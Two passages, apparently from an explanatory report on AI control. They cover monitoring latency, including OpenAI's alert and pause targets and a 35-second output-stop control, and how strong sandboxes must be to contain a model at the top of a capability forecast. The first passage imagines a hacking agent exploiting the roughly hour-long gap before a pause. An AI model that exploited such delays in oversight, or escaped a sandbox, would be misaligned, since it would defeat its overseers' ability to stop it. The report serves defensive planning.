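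Monitoring can shorten the delay but not remove it. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. If the August targets still apply, a model could keep acting for about an hour after the system first flagged a concern, which is long enough for a capable hacking agent to do a lot.

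Before the stage begins, the sandbox and the network restrictions therefore have to be strong enough to contain a model at the upper bound of the forecast. In the worked example, the developer expects a score of 26% at the end of the second stage but should prepare for 43%, the total with margin and allowance. Short stages help here too, because the strongest model available to attack the sandbox in tests is then only slightly less capable than the model the sandbox has to contain.
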